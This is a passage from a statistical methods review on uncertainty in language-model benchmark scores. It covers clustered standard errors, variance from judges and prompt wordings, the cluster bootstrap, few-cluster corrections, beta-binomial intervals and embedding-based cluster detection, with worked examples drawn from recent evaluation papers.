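sᵢ = μ + b + eᵢ

Here b is the amount by which the chosen wording or judge shifts every score. It has mean zero and variance τ² over the wordings or judges that the evaluator might have chosen. The remainder eᵢ is independent from item to item and has variance σ². Averaging over n items shrinks the independent parts but leaves b unchanged, so

Var(s̄) = τ² + σ²/n

Adding items does not reduce the contribution of τ², the variance of b, to the variance of the mean score. Any two scores share only b, so their correlation is ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The effective sample size for k clusters is at most k/ρ, and here k = 1, so it cannot exceed 1/ρ. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, a benchmark can be no more precise than 100 independent items, however many items it has.

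Suppose a model has 70% accuracy and the choice of wording shifts its score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then ρ is only 0.0019, and the ceiling is 525 items.

| Items | Naive 95% interval | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±9.8 points | 93% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±4.8 points | 75% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±4.0 points | 34% |

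As with passages and repositories, whether τ² belongs in the interval depends on the claim. The naive interval is correct for the model's accuracy with this exact prompt and judge, where b is a constant, but an interval for accuracy under any reasonable prompt or judge has to include τ², because b is then a single draw. The evaluator cannot estimate τ² from one run, because every score contains the same b. Estimating it requires repeating at least some items with other wordings or judges. Averaging over V independently chosen wordings then reduces their contribution to the variance from τ² to τ²/V.

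Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates these contributions on real benchmarks. In one analysis, three judge models graded 141 prompt-and-response pairs from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under several prompt wordings. Differences between the judges' average grades accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements over particular items for 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge's grades for 12.4%. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

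The problem is smaller for multiple-choice tests with an answer key, which have no judge. On MMLU, Messing found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt wordings. That range suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 0.7 points, so the ceiling would be around 2,700 items. A ceiling that high hardly matters for a test of a few hundred questions, but it does for one with more than ten thousand.

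Including τ² when the claim does not require it makes intervals too wide. Messing's intervals allow for a change of judges, so when the target was a fixed panel, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

### How much a judge's preferences matter

A judge distorts comparisons between models when it scores one model's answers higher, relative to the rest, than other judges would. Being strict with every model lowers all the scores but does not affect comparisons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this distortion with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judge models each graded the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three well-known sets of open-ended tasks, and from a fourth set that Anand built to separate systems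 well.

In Anand's formula for the error of a comparison, the variance due to judges favouring particular systems is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items. This variance corresponds to τ². Anand expresses the result as a reliability, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between systems. The conventional standard, which Anand uses, is 0.8. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60.

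That figure depends heavily on which judges are treated as possible choices. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 for MT-Bench and reached 0.83 to 0.93 for the other three sets. The six-judge figures are the better guide, because an evaluator who would never have used the weak judge has no reason to include the variation it adds in the error bar. There is still a ceiling with current judges, but it is often high enough.

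Researchers still usually leave the choice of judge out of the margin of error. Anand found that resampling only the items gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the smallest detectable difference between two systems, across all nine judges, was 0.58 to 1.24 points. The usual margins were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. The median of 60 published improvements, converted to the same scale, was 0.28 points.

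The grading method can matter more than the number of judges. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving points, the ceiling rose to 0.986, and a single judge was enough. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling for MT-Bench. However, in pairwise judging a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

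### Panels whose members make the same mistakes

Adding judges also helps only up to a limit if their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

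The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the effective panel sizes were 2.35 and 2.48. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models could give different figures.

Averaging more judges makes a score more stable but doesn't remove a mistake they all make. When Anand averaged two or three judges, the variance from judges favouring particular systems fell almost exactly as it would for independent judges. However, Anand measured how judges differ from one another, which can't reveal an error they all share. Kohli compared the judges with human labels, which can reveal shared errors.

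The correlation that Kohli found can limit a benchmark score in different ways, depending on its cause. If the judges all get the same difficult items wrong, those errors can average out over many items, but errors from a shared bias toward one answer cannot. The judges in Kohli's study had such a bias. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the errors were answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

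The same arithmetic applies to human judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many judgments are needed for a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model's answers to another's. If the true preference is 55% to 45%, the test needs 1,051 independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of judgments, it needs 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1,000.

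Lee's correlations are hypothetical. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers. But few prompts there occur more than once, so there was little such correlation to account for. The check also could not detect a preference shared by the site's users as a whole, such as a liking for longer answers. Such a preference would matter only for claims about people in general, rather than about the site's voters.

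## Clustered standard errors, the cluster bootstrap and the problem of few clusters

The design effect formula requires a value for ρ, but an evaluator usually has only the scores. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap estimate the uncertainty directly from the scores, if the evaluator knows which items belong to the same cluster. Both work well with hundreds of clusters. With a dozen, their intervals are somewhat too narrow, and with four they are badly wrong unless the evaluator corrects them.

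### The clustered standard error by hand

The naive standard error leaves out the covariances between items. The clustered standard error adds an estimate of the covariances within clusters and assumes that those between clusters are zero. Miller gives it as

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄) ]

where SE is the naive standard error and sᵢ,c is the score on item i of cluster c. Each product is positive when two items from the same cluster are both above or both below the average, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The formula allows clusters of different sizes, and different correlations within them.

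Suppose a model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets 6 of the 12 right. The average score is 0.5, so each score is 0.5 above or below it.

| Passage | Scores | Sum of products over pairs | Sum of deviations | Square of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
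| Total | | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The 12 squared deviations add up to 3, so V = 3/11 = 0.273 and the naive standard error is √(0.273/12) = 0.151. The products add up to 2, and 2/144 = 0.0139. Adding this to the naive variance of 0.0227 gives 0.0366, so the clustered standard error is 0.191. The 95% interval widens from ±30 to ±37 points.

A quicker way to compute the clustered standard error is to sum the deviations within each passage first. The square of that sum equals the passage's squared deviations plus the products, so if R_c is the sum for cluster c, the clustered standard error is almost exactly √(Σ R_c²)/n. Here that is √5/12 = 0.186, which differs slightly from 0.191 only because V divides by n − 1 instead of n.

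The shortcut shows that the estimate uses only one number per passage, so twelve scores from four passages provide only four numbers for estimating a variance. With a single cluster, the variance cannot be estimated, because the deviations from the average always add up to zero. If an evaluator treated a benchmark with one prompt wording or one judge as a single cluster, the formula would give a standard error of practically zero, although the true uncertainty might be large.

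### Correcting for the number of clusters

G is the number of clusters (k in the earlier formulas). The formula uses deviations from the benchmark's own average instead of the true accuracy μ, and these are too small because the average is computed from the same clusters. With clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, so the usual correction is to multiply it by G/(G − 1). For the four passages, that gives 5/144 × 4/3 = 0.0463, and the standard error rises to 0.215.

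The corrected variance is right on average, but with few clusters it is very noisy. If the averages of the G clusters are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is √(2/(G − 1)) times the true variance. That is 82% of the true variance for four clusters and 14% for 100. When the estimate is low, the interval is too narrow and more likely to miss μ. The t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom compensates with a larger multiplier, which for four clusters is 3.18 instead of 1.96.

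The interval for the four passages is then ±68 points, or −18% to 118%, which includes every possible score. The naive interval, 20% to 80%, was misleadingly narrow.

The table shows how quickly the problem shrinks as the number of clusters grows. It assumes equal cluster sizes and roughly normal cluster averages. "Uncorrected" means the shortcut formula with a multiplier of 1.96.

| Clusters | t multiplier | Corrected width / uncorrected width | Coverage of uncorrected 95% interval |
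|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.87 | 81% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.17 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.10 | 93% |
| 40 | 2.02 | 1.05 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 95% |

Miller's paper uses neither correction. This makes little difference for the benchmarks Miller tested, where the clustered standard errors were up to three times the naive ones. MGSM had the fewest clusters, 250, and with that many the two corrections together widen the interval by less than 1%. Leaving them out would matter for SWE-bench Verified, which has only 12 repositories.

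### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It treats the benchmark as a miniature super-population and draws new benchmarks from it:

1. Draw G clusters at random from the benchmark's G clusters, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the items of each drawn cluster together, and compute the average score over them.
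3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000.
4. Take the standard deviation of these averages as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

An ordinary bootstrap would resample single items in the first step. That would break up the clusters and reproduce the naive standard error.

With four passages there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, so we can calculate the result exactly. The standard deviation of the averages is 0.186, the same as the shortcut formula gives, and the percentile interval is 17% to 83%. The two methods always agree on the standard deviation for a plain average and clusters of equal size, so the bootstrap has the same bias as the uncorrected formula. The percentile interval also leaves out the larger t multiplier. More repetitions don't help, because they only approximate the distribution of draws from the same four passages more closely.

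For simple averages, Miller is right to call bootstrapping unnecessary. It is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as a ranking of models from head-to-head comparisons. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 groups of four related research papers and had each model propose one experiment per group. A judge model compared every pair of proposals within each group, making six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. The comparisons within a group are dependent because an unusually good proposal affects all three of its comparisons.

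Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals for the models' ability scores by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to design effects of about 1.2 to 1.6. With both methods, the ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, because neighbours in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 while the wider intervals were only about ±0.16. The ranking may not be as stable on benchmarks where the top models' scores are much closer together.

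The judge's inconsistency threatened this ranking more than clustering did. In 250 of the 1,200 comparisons, the judge did not pick the same winner after the two proposals switched order, and the ranking excludes them. Wang and colleagues calculated that if the lower-ranked model had won all 250, the top two models would have traded ranks, and so would the bottom two.

### Cluster sizes and weights

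When clusters differ in size, the evaluator has to decide whether to weight clusters or observations equally. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks in simulated workspaces, runs each task several times. In its pilot, runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. Its bootstrap averages the runs of each task and then resamples the tasks, so every task counts equally. Averaging over all runs would give more weight to tasks with more runs, and would therefore estimate a different quantity.

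*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, illustrates the difference. It has 11 tasks and reports both bootstrap intervals that pool all runs and t-intervals that weight tasks equally. The point estimates also differ where some tasks have fewer runs than others.

*ClawsBench* describes its task-level bootstrap as conservative. The method is more conservative than resampling single runs, but its intervals are still too narrow for capability scores based on only 20 tasks. With both corrections, they would be about 10% wider.

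Very unequal clusters cause a more serious problem. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write that there is "no magic number" of clusters above which the standard methods become reliable. Twenty are enough in favourable cases, but more than 200 are needed in unfavourable ones. They cite an extreme simulation, with half the sample in one of 201 clusters, in which tests that should wrongly reject a true value 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time. Many tiny clusters beside a reasonable number of large ones do little harm, but they also add little information, so a benchmark with 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones effectively has 5 clusters.

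### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the strongest case against using these methods for benchmarks. They argue that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred items should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem, clustered or not, and they recommend Bayesian intervals for clustered items.

Their first experiment has no clusters. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items), 80,000 benchmarks in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, as mentioned earlier.

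This average combines very different levels of coverage at different accuracies. An exact calculation for 100 independent items gives a coverage of 94.3% when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 87.7% when it is 95%. When the true accuracy is near 100%, a few extra right answers by chance both raise the score and shrink the standard error. If a model gets every item right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

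The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate accuracy θ instead of from the observed score. It contains every θ for which

|s̄ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In the simulations, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both had about the right coverage, even for very small benchmarks. For independent items, the problems with intervals based on the central limit theorem are therefore not a reason to choose Bayesian methods in particular.

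In an experiment with clusters, Bowyer and colleagues compared central-limit, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each in one version that ignored the clusters and one that accounted for them. Only the Bayesian interval that accounted for clusters had the right coverage at every sample size tested.

### The beta-binomial model

That Bayesian interval comes from a model of how clustered scores arise:

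- θ ~ Beta(1, 1): the model's overall accuracy, which the interval should contain, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
- d ~ Gamma(1, 1): a positive number d sets how similar the clusters are.
- θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)): cluster t has its own accuracy, which varies around θ.
- y_i,t ~ Bernoulli(θ_t): the model gets each item in the cluster right with probability θ_t.

The cluster accuracies have mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). Since ρ is the variance between clusters divided by θ(1 − θ), it follows that

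ρ = 1/(d + 1)

When d is large, the model's accuracy is nearly the same in every cluster and ρ is close to 0, but when d is small, the model gets nearly everything right in some clusters and nearly everything wrong in others.

The cluster accuracies θ_t are not of interest in themselves, and integrating over them leaves a formula with only θ and d. The number of right answers Y_t among the N_t items of a cluster then has a beta-binomial distribution:

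P(Y_t = y) = C(N_t, y) × B(y + dθ, N_t − y + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here C(N_t, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from N_t, and B is the beta function.

To turn this into an interval, Bowyer and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives random guesses weights according to how well they explain the data:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs (θ, d) from their prior distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability of the observed results, which is the product of P(Y_t) over all clusters.
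3. Draw from the 10,000 values of θ again, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new collection.

The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, given the statistical model and its priors. Most readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

For the four passages, with 3, 2, 0 and 1 right answers, numerical integration of the same model gives an interval of about 19% to 81%. This is far narrower than the corrected t-interval because the model restricts accuracies to between 0 and 1 and assumes a particular shape for the variation between passages. Under the model, for example, a passage with three right answers out of three would be very unlikely if overall accuracy were 5%.

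### What the simulation can prove

The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to succeed in the clustered experiment because Bowyer and colleagues drew θ and d from the method's own priors and generated the scores from its model. Its 95% credible intervals must then contain the true value in 95% of simulations, apart from small errors in the importance sampling. The experiment shows that the other methods fall short, but not that the Bayesian method would do well on real benchmarks.

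The paper reports checks in which the prior was wrong. These drew the true accuracy from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the method still assumed a uniform prior. With independent items, the wrong priors made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this effect shrank quickly as items were added. With clusters, the coverage of the Bayesian intervals stayed close to ideal and the other methods still performed poorly on small benchmarks, so the result does not depend on a uniform distribution of accuracies.

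All these checks changed only the distribution of θ and still drew d from Gamma(1, 1), the method's own prior. This prior implies very strong clustering, with an average ρ of 0.60 and a less than 2% probability that ρ is below 0.2. Miller's measurements imply values of ρ from 0.09 for RACE-H to at most 0.54 for DROP. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tested the methods mostly on clusters whose items are more alike than those in real benchmarks, and never tested how their method performs when its prior is wrong about the amount of clustering.

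With few clusters, the scores contain little information about ρ, so the prior strongly influences the estimate. If the true ρ is 0.05, the prior should pull the estimate upwards and make the interval too wide. That is a safer error than making it too narrow, but it could hide real differences between models.

The sampling method also works poorly when clustering is weak. Under the prior, the probability that ρ is 0.09 or less is about 1 in 25,000, so 10,000 draws will usually include no such value. On a benchmark like RACE-H, whose 1,045 passages determine ρ fairly well, a few draws would get nearly all the weight, and the interval would be unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues intend their method for small benchmarks, where this matters less. Both problems are easy to solve by putting a uniform prior on ρ itself, setting d = 1/ρ − 1, and computing the probabilities on a grid of values for θ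 and ρ.

### Frequentist methods for few clusters

Survey statisticians and econometricians have worked on the problem of few clusters for decades. Bowyer and colleagues, however, justify the Bayesian approach partly on the grounds that they know of "no readily available frequentist methods" tailored to clustered data of this kind.

The closest match for right-or-wrong items is a Wilson interval with an adjusted sample size, which Anglin recommends for language models that classify several texts by the same person. It builds on a method for surveys that Korn and Graubard published in 1998. The evaluator estimates the variance of the score from the clusters and calculates

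n* = [s̄(1 − s̄) / estimated variance] × (1.96/t)²

where t is the multiplier for G − 1 degrees of freedom. The first factor is the effective sample size, and the second reduces it further when there are few clusters. The evaluator then uses n* in place of n in the Wilson formula. For the four passages, the effective sample size is 0.25/0.0463 = 5.4 and n* is 2.05, so the 12 answers are worth about two independent ones. The interval is 10% to 90%.

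| Method | 95% interval for the four passages |
|---|---|
| Naive | 20% to 80% |
| Clustered, multiplier 1.96 | 13% to 87% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | 17% to 83% |
| Clustered, with G/(G − 1) and t | −18% to 118% |
| Wilson with n* | 10% to 90% |
| Beta-binomial | 19% to 81% |

The disagreement shows that with four clusters, the interval depends more on the choice of method than on the data. The adjusted Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%, as the beta-binomial interval does, and needs no prior. But if a model gets every item right, the estimated variance is zero and n* is undefined, so the evaluator has to assume a design effect or use the Bayesian model.

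Econometricians have developed two kinds of correction, mainly for averages and regressions. The first kind, bias-reduced variance estimators, replaces the single factor G/(G − 1) with a separate factor for each cluster. For an average, if w_c is cluster c's share of the items, the CV2 estimator divides R_c² by 1 − w_c. CV3 divides it by (1 − w_c)² and multiplies the sum over clusters by (G − 1)/G.

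With clusters of equal size, CV2 and CV3 both reduce to the usual correction, G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. The corrections differ when one cluster is large, because it pulls the average towards itself and so makes its own deviations too small. Django, for example, accounts for 37% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench. The usual correction for 12 clusters multiplies Django's contribution to the variance by 1.09, while CV2 multiplies it by 1.59 and CV3 by 2.31.

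CV3 is also a jackknife estimate, so it is easy to compute. One leaves out each cluster in turn, recalculates the average, and multiplies the sum of the squared changes by (G − 1)/G. MacKinnon and colleagues report that CV3 tends to be the most reliable of the three.

Another problem with unequal clusters is that G − 1 can overstate the degrees of freedom for the t multiplier. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, combine a bias-reduced variance estimate with degrees of freedom estimated from the data, which can be far below G − 1.

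The other correction is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every simulated sample and changes the signs of its deviations:

1. Choose a candidate value for the true accuracy and subtract it from every score.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster, and reverse the signs of all its deviations if the coin comes up heads.
3. Divide the new average deviation by its own clustered standard error.
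4. Repeat many times, and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the one from the actual data. That share is the p-value.
5. Include in the 95% interval every candidate value with a p-value of at least 0.05.

Each sample simulated by the wild cluster bootstrap has the same clusters as the benchmark, so it keeps the same mixture of large and small ones, which an ordinary cluster bootstrap does not. The procedure also compares ratios, each computed with its own noisy standard error, so it allows for the noise that the t multiplier is meant to cover. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend it almost routinely for regressions. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) combines it with the jackknife and reports better results in simulations with few or very unequal clusters.

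The wild bootstrap also has a limit, because G clusters allow only 2^G patterns of signs. Four passages allow 16 patterns, and reversing every sign gives a result equally far from zero, so the p-value can never be below 2/16, or 0.125. The 95% interval therefore excludes no values, like the t-interval. Rejecting any value at the 5% level requires at least six clusters. A variant by Matthew Webb multiplies each cluster's deviations by one of six numbers instead of ±1, which gives 1,296 patterns for four clusters.

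### Tests on model evaluations

Evidence on how these corrections perform in language-model evaluations is recent and limited, but it agrees with the theory. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks and has 15 cases with many records each. In a simulation based on the observed case sizes and success rates, nominal 95% intervals from the percentile cluster bootstrap had 91% coverage with 12 cases and 92% with 15, almost exactly the coverage expected from the t-distribution for equal clusters. Clustered t-intervals with G − 1 degrees of freedom had 93% to 95% coverage.

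The t-intervals had better coverage and were only one to three points wider at each end. Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals for comparing two models on independent items and dismissed them as too wide to be useful on small benchmarks, which is true with three or four independent units but not with a dozen.

*Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) reports a larger gap in a simulation from outside model evaluation. With 10 clusters, bootstrap intervals had 86% to 87% coverage and intervals from the usual clustered standard error had 88%, while jackknife intervals had about 95%. The simulation estimated a more complicated quantity than an average, which may be why the uncorrected methods did worse than the t-distribution would predict.

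Forty clusters can still be too few when an evaluator makes several claims at once. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, simulated sets of ten intervals for agents on 40 tasks, aiming for all ten to be right 95% of the time. With intervals based on the normal distribution, all ten were right 90.6% to 93.5% of the time. Getting all ten right requires each interval to extend further into the tails, where the normal and t-distributions differ more. Intervals that used the t-distribution and divided the permitted error equally among the ten claims achieved 96.4% to 97.6%, so they were slightly too wide.

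The wild cluster bootstrap has been less thoroughly tested in this field. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied it to model outputs from 22 tasks, and the p-value of the main result rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. If the first p-value came from a normal distribution, simply using a t-distribution with 21 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.0013, which is most of the increase. *SayDo* used a closely related method, an exact test that considers every way of reversing the signs of its 11 task differences.

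These two applications show that the method is practical, but they can't be used to measure its coverage because the true values are unknown. No one seems to have directly compared the beta-binomial model, the adjusted Wilson interval and the wild cluster bootstrap on simulated benchmarks with a ρ between 0.05 and 0.5. Until someone does, a clustered t-interval is a reasonable default for a dozen or more clusters of similar size, and the adjusted Wilson interval or the beta-binomial model is reasonable for scores near 0% or 100%. With four or five clusters, an evaluator would do better to report the score on each cluster than to rely on any of these intervals.

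## Finding clusters that no one has labelled

Clustered standard errors, the cluster bootstrap and the beta-binomial model all require the evaluator to know which items belong together. This is easy on a reading benchmark, because every question comes with its passage. Other benchmarks contain unlabelled near-duplicates. A safety tester who finds a request that a model handles badly may write 20 variants of it, and two contributors to a mathematics benchmark may write almost the same problem. An evaluator who doesn't notice such duplicates will report the naive standard error.

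Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, look for unlabelled clusters by comparing text embeddings of the items. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Items whose embeddings are close together are candidates for a cluster.

### How clustered the texts are

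To test for clusters, Llewellyn and colleagues use the Hopkins statistic, which Hopkins and Skellam devised in 1954 to study whether plants grow in clumps. It compares a sample of real items with the same number of random points, spread uniformly over the same space. Let u be the distance from a random point to the nearest item, and w the distance from a sampled item to the nearest other item. Then

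H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the items are spread evenly, the two kinds of distance are similar and H is about 0.5. If the items form clumps, most random points land in the empty space between them, so u is much larger than w and H approaches 1.

Across 15 sets of items, H ranged from 0.61 for copyright-related requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for world history questions from MMLU. It was 0.72 for HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text; 0.71 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems; and 0.67 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

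Values of H above 0.5 are weaker evidence of clusters than they seem. Evenly spread points give 0.5, but a single group with a dense middle gives more. If 165 data points come from one bell-shaped cloud in several hundred independent dimensions, and the random points are spread over the smallest box that encloses the cloud, the random points are about 1.4 times as far from the nearest data point as the data points are from each other. H is then about 0.58 without any clusters. MMLU's 165 college biology questions had an H of 0.62. Oddly, the HarmBench copyright items had the lowest H of all, even though Llewellyn and colleagues describe them as falling into well-separated groups on a two-dimensional map.

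### From embeddings to a corrected score

The number of clusters is unknown, so the method tries many possibilities and weights them by importance sampling, as Bowyer and colleagues do for known clusters. For n items, each answered several times, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number B from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and a probability of 0.01, and set the number of clusters S to B + 1, or to n if that is smaller.
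2. Start with every item on its own and repeatedly merge the most similar groups, as measured by their embeddings, until S clusters remain.
3. Draw one success rate for each cluster from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, counted over all answers to all items in the cluster.
4. Average the S rates, giving every cluster the same weight.
5. Weight the result by the probability of the observed scores under this clustering. Clusterings that group items with similar success rates get more weight.

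After 10,000 repetitions, the weighted averages give an estimate and a credible interval. The text alone determines which items merge first, and the scores affect only the number of clusters.

The prior on the number of clusters is centred on about half the number of items, and it becomes relatively narrower as the number of items grows. For 64 items, it puts 95% of its probability on about 22 to 44 clusters, which fits Llewellyn and colleagues' description of it as "relatively diffuse". For 1,000 items, the range is only about 457 to 545. Hardly any of 10,000 draws would exceed 590, so the method would find an average of at least 1.7 items per cluster even if no two items had anything in common. Llewellyn and colleagues report that only strongly informative priors changed the results, but they checked this on sets of 36 to 64 items.

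### Tests on four data sets

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that checks language models for vulnerabilities. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered every item 25 times. The researchers then used the method to predict the success rates of held-out items. Compared with versions that ignored clusters, it reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% and raised the log probability of the held-out results by 20 to 450.

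These gains are good evidence that, on such data, items with similar wording have similar success rates, but they don't show how well the intervals cover the true rate. Llewellyn and colleagues used human labels to spread each cluster across the training and test items, so most test items came from clusters that also appeared in training. Testing coverage would require drawing new clusters and counting how often the interval contained the true rate.

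The paper also concludes that current approaches overestimate the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These factors are the number of items divided by the number of clusters, which equals the design effect only if ρ is 1. ρ may be close to 1 when each item's score is an average over 25 answers, if all items in a cluster share one success rate. With one answer per item, ρ is usually much lower. For clusters of 5.6 items and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.9.

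The upper figure also depends on very few draws. The smallest set has 36 items, so a factor of 5.6 means six or seven clusters, and only about 10 of 10,000 draws from the prior have seven or fewer. In the larger sets, usually no draw would have so few clusters relative to the number of items.

### Why the corrected intervals are narrower

If the naive interval assumes more independent items than there are, a corrected interval should be wider. But the interval based on embeddings was narrower in all eight combinations of model and data set. The table shows the success rates and intervals for Mamba-2.8B. Llewellyn and colleagues do not state the level of these intervals, though they use 90% elsewhere.

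| Data set | Items | Naive | Bayesian, no clusters | Bayesian, clusters from embeddings | Bayesian, clusters from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | 58 | 31% (22–40) | 32% (31–32) | 26% (24–28) | 20% (20–20) |
| Repeat | 36 | 59% (54–65) | 59% (59–59) | 58% (56–60) | 59% (58–59) |
| Latent injection | 64 | 41% (36–46) | 41% (40–41) | 43% (39–46) | 46% (45–46) |
| JavaScript | 64 | 4% (2–6) | 7% (6–9) | 5% (4–5) | 5% (4–6) |

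The Bayesian intervals are narrower than the naive ones even without clusters, so clustering cannot be the reason they are narrow. They are narrow because the Bayesian model averages the success rate over the clusters in the data set. The intervals include uncertainty only about each cluster's success rate and the number of clusters, and 25 answers per item leave little of that uncertainty. They do not include how much the average would change with a new sample of clusters.

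That variation can be much larger. Suppose 58 items form 12 clusters of similar size, whose success rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The standard error of the average success rate is 35/√12, or about 10 points, and with the t multiplier of 2.20 the 95% interval is ±22 points. The interval from embeddings for the ANSI escape data is ±2 points, which may be reasonable for a claim about these particular clusters but does not include uncertainty about others like them.

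The uniform prior on each cluster's rate causes a different error. It has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to each cluster. If every item is its own cluster with 25 answers and the observed rate is 4%, the average item goes from 1 success in 25 to 2 in 27, or 7.4%. This explains the 7% in the JavaScript row, where the interval of 6% to 9% excludes the observed rate. Separate uniform priors also imply a prior on the clusters' average that is far from uniform, since the average of 64 independent uniform rates is almost always between 43% and 57%. The beta-binomial model avoids this by giving the overall rate its own prior, and its interval also allows for new clusters.

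### Equal weights for unequal clusters

Giving every cluster the same weight also changes the estimand. Suppose 40 of 58 items are variants of one request, with a success rate of 10%, and the other 18 are unrelated items with a rate of 50%. The average over items is 22%, but the average over the 19 clusters is 48% because the 40 variants together count as much as one unrelated item.

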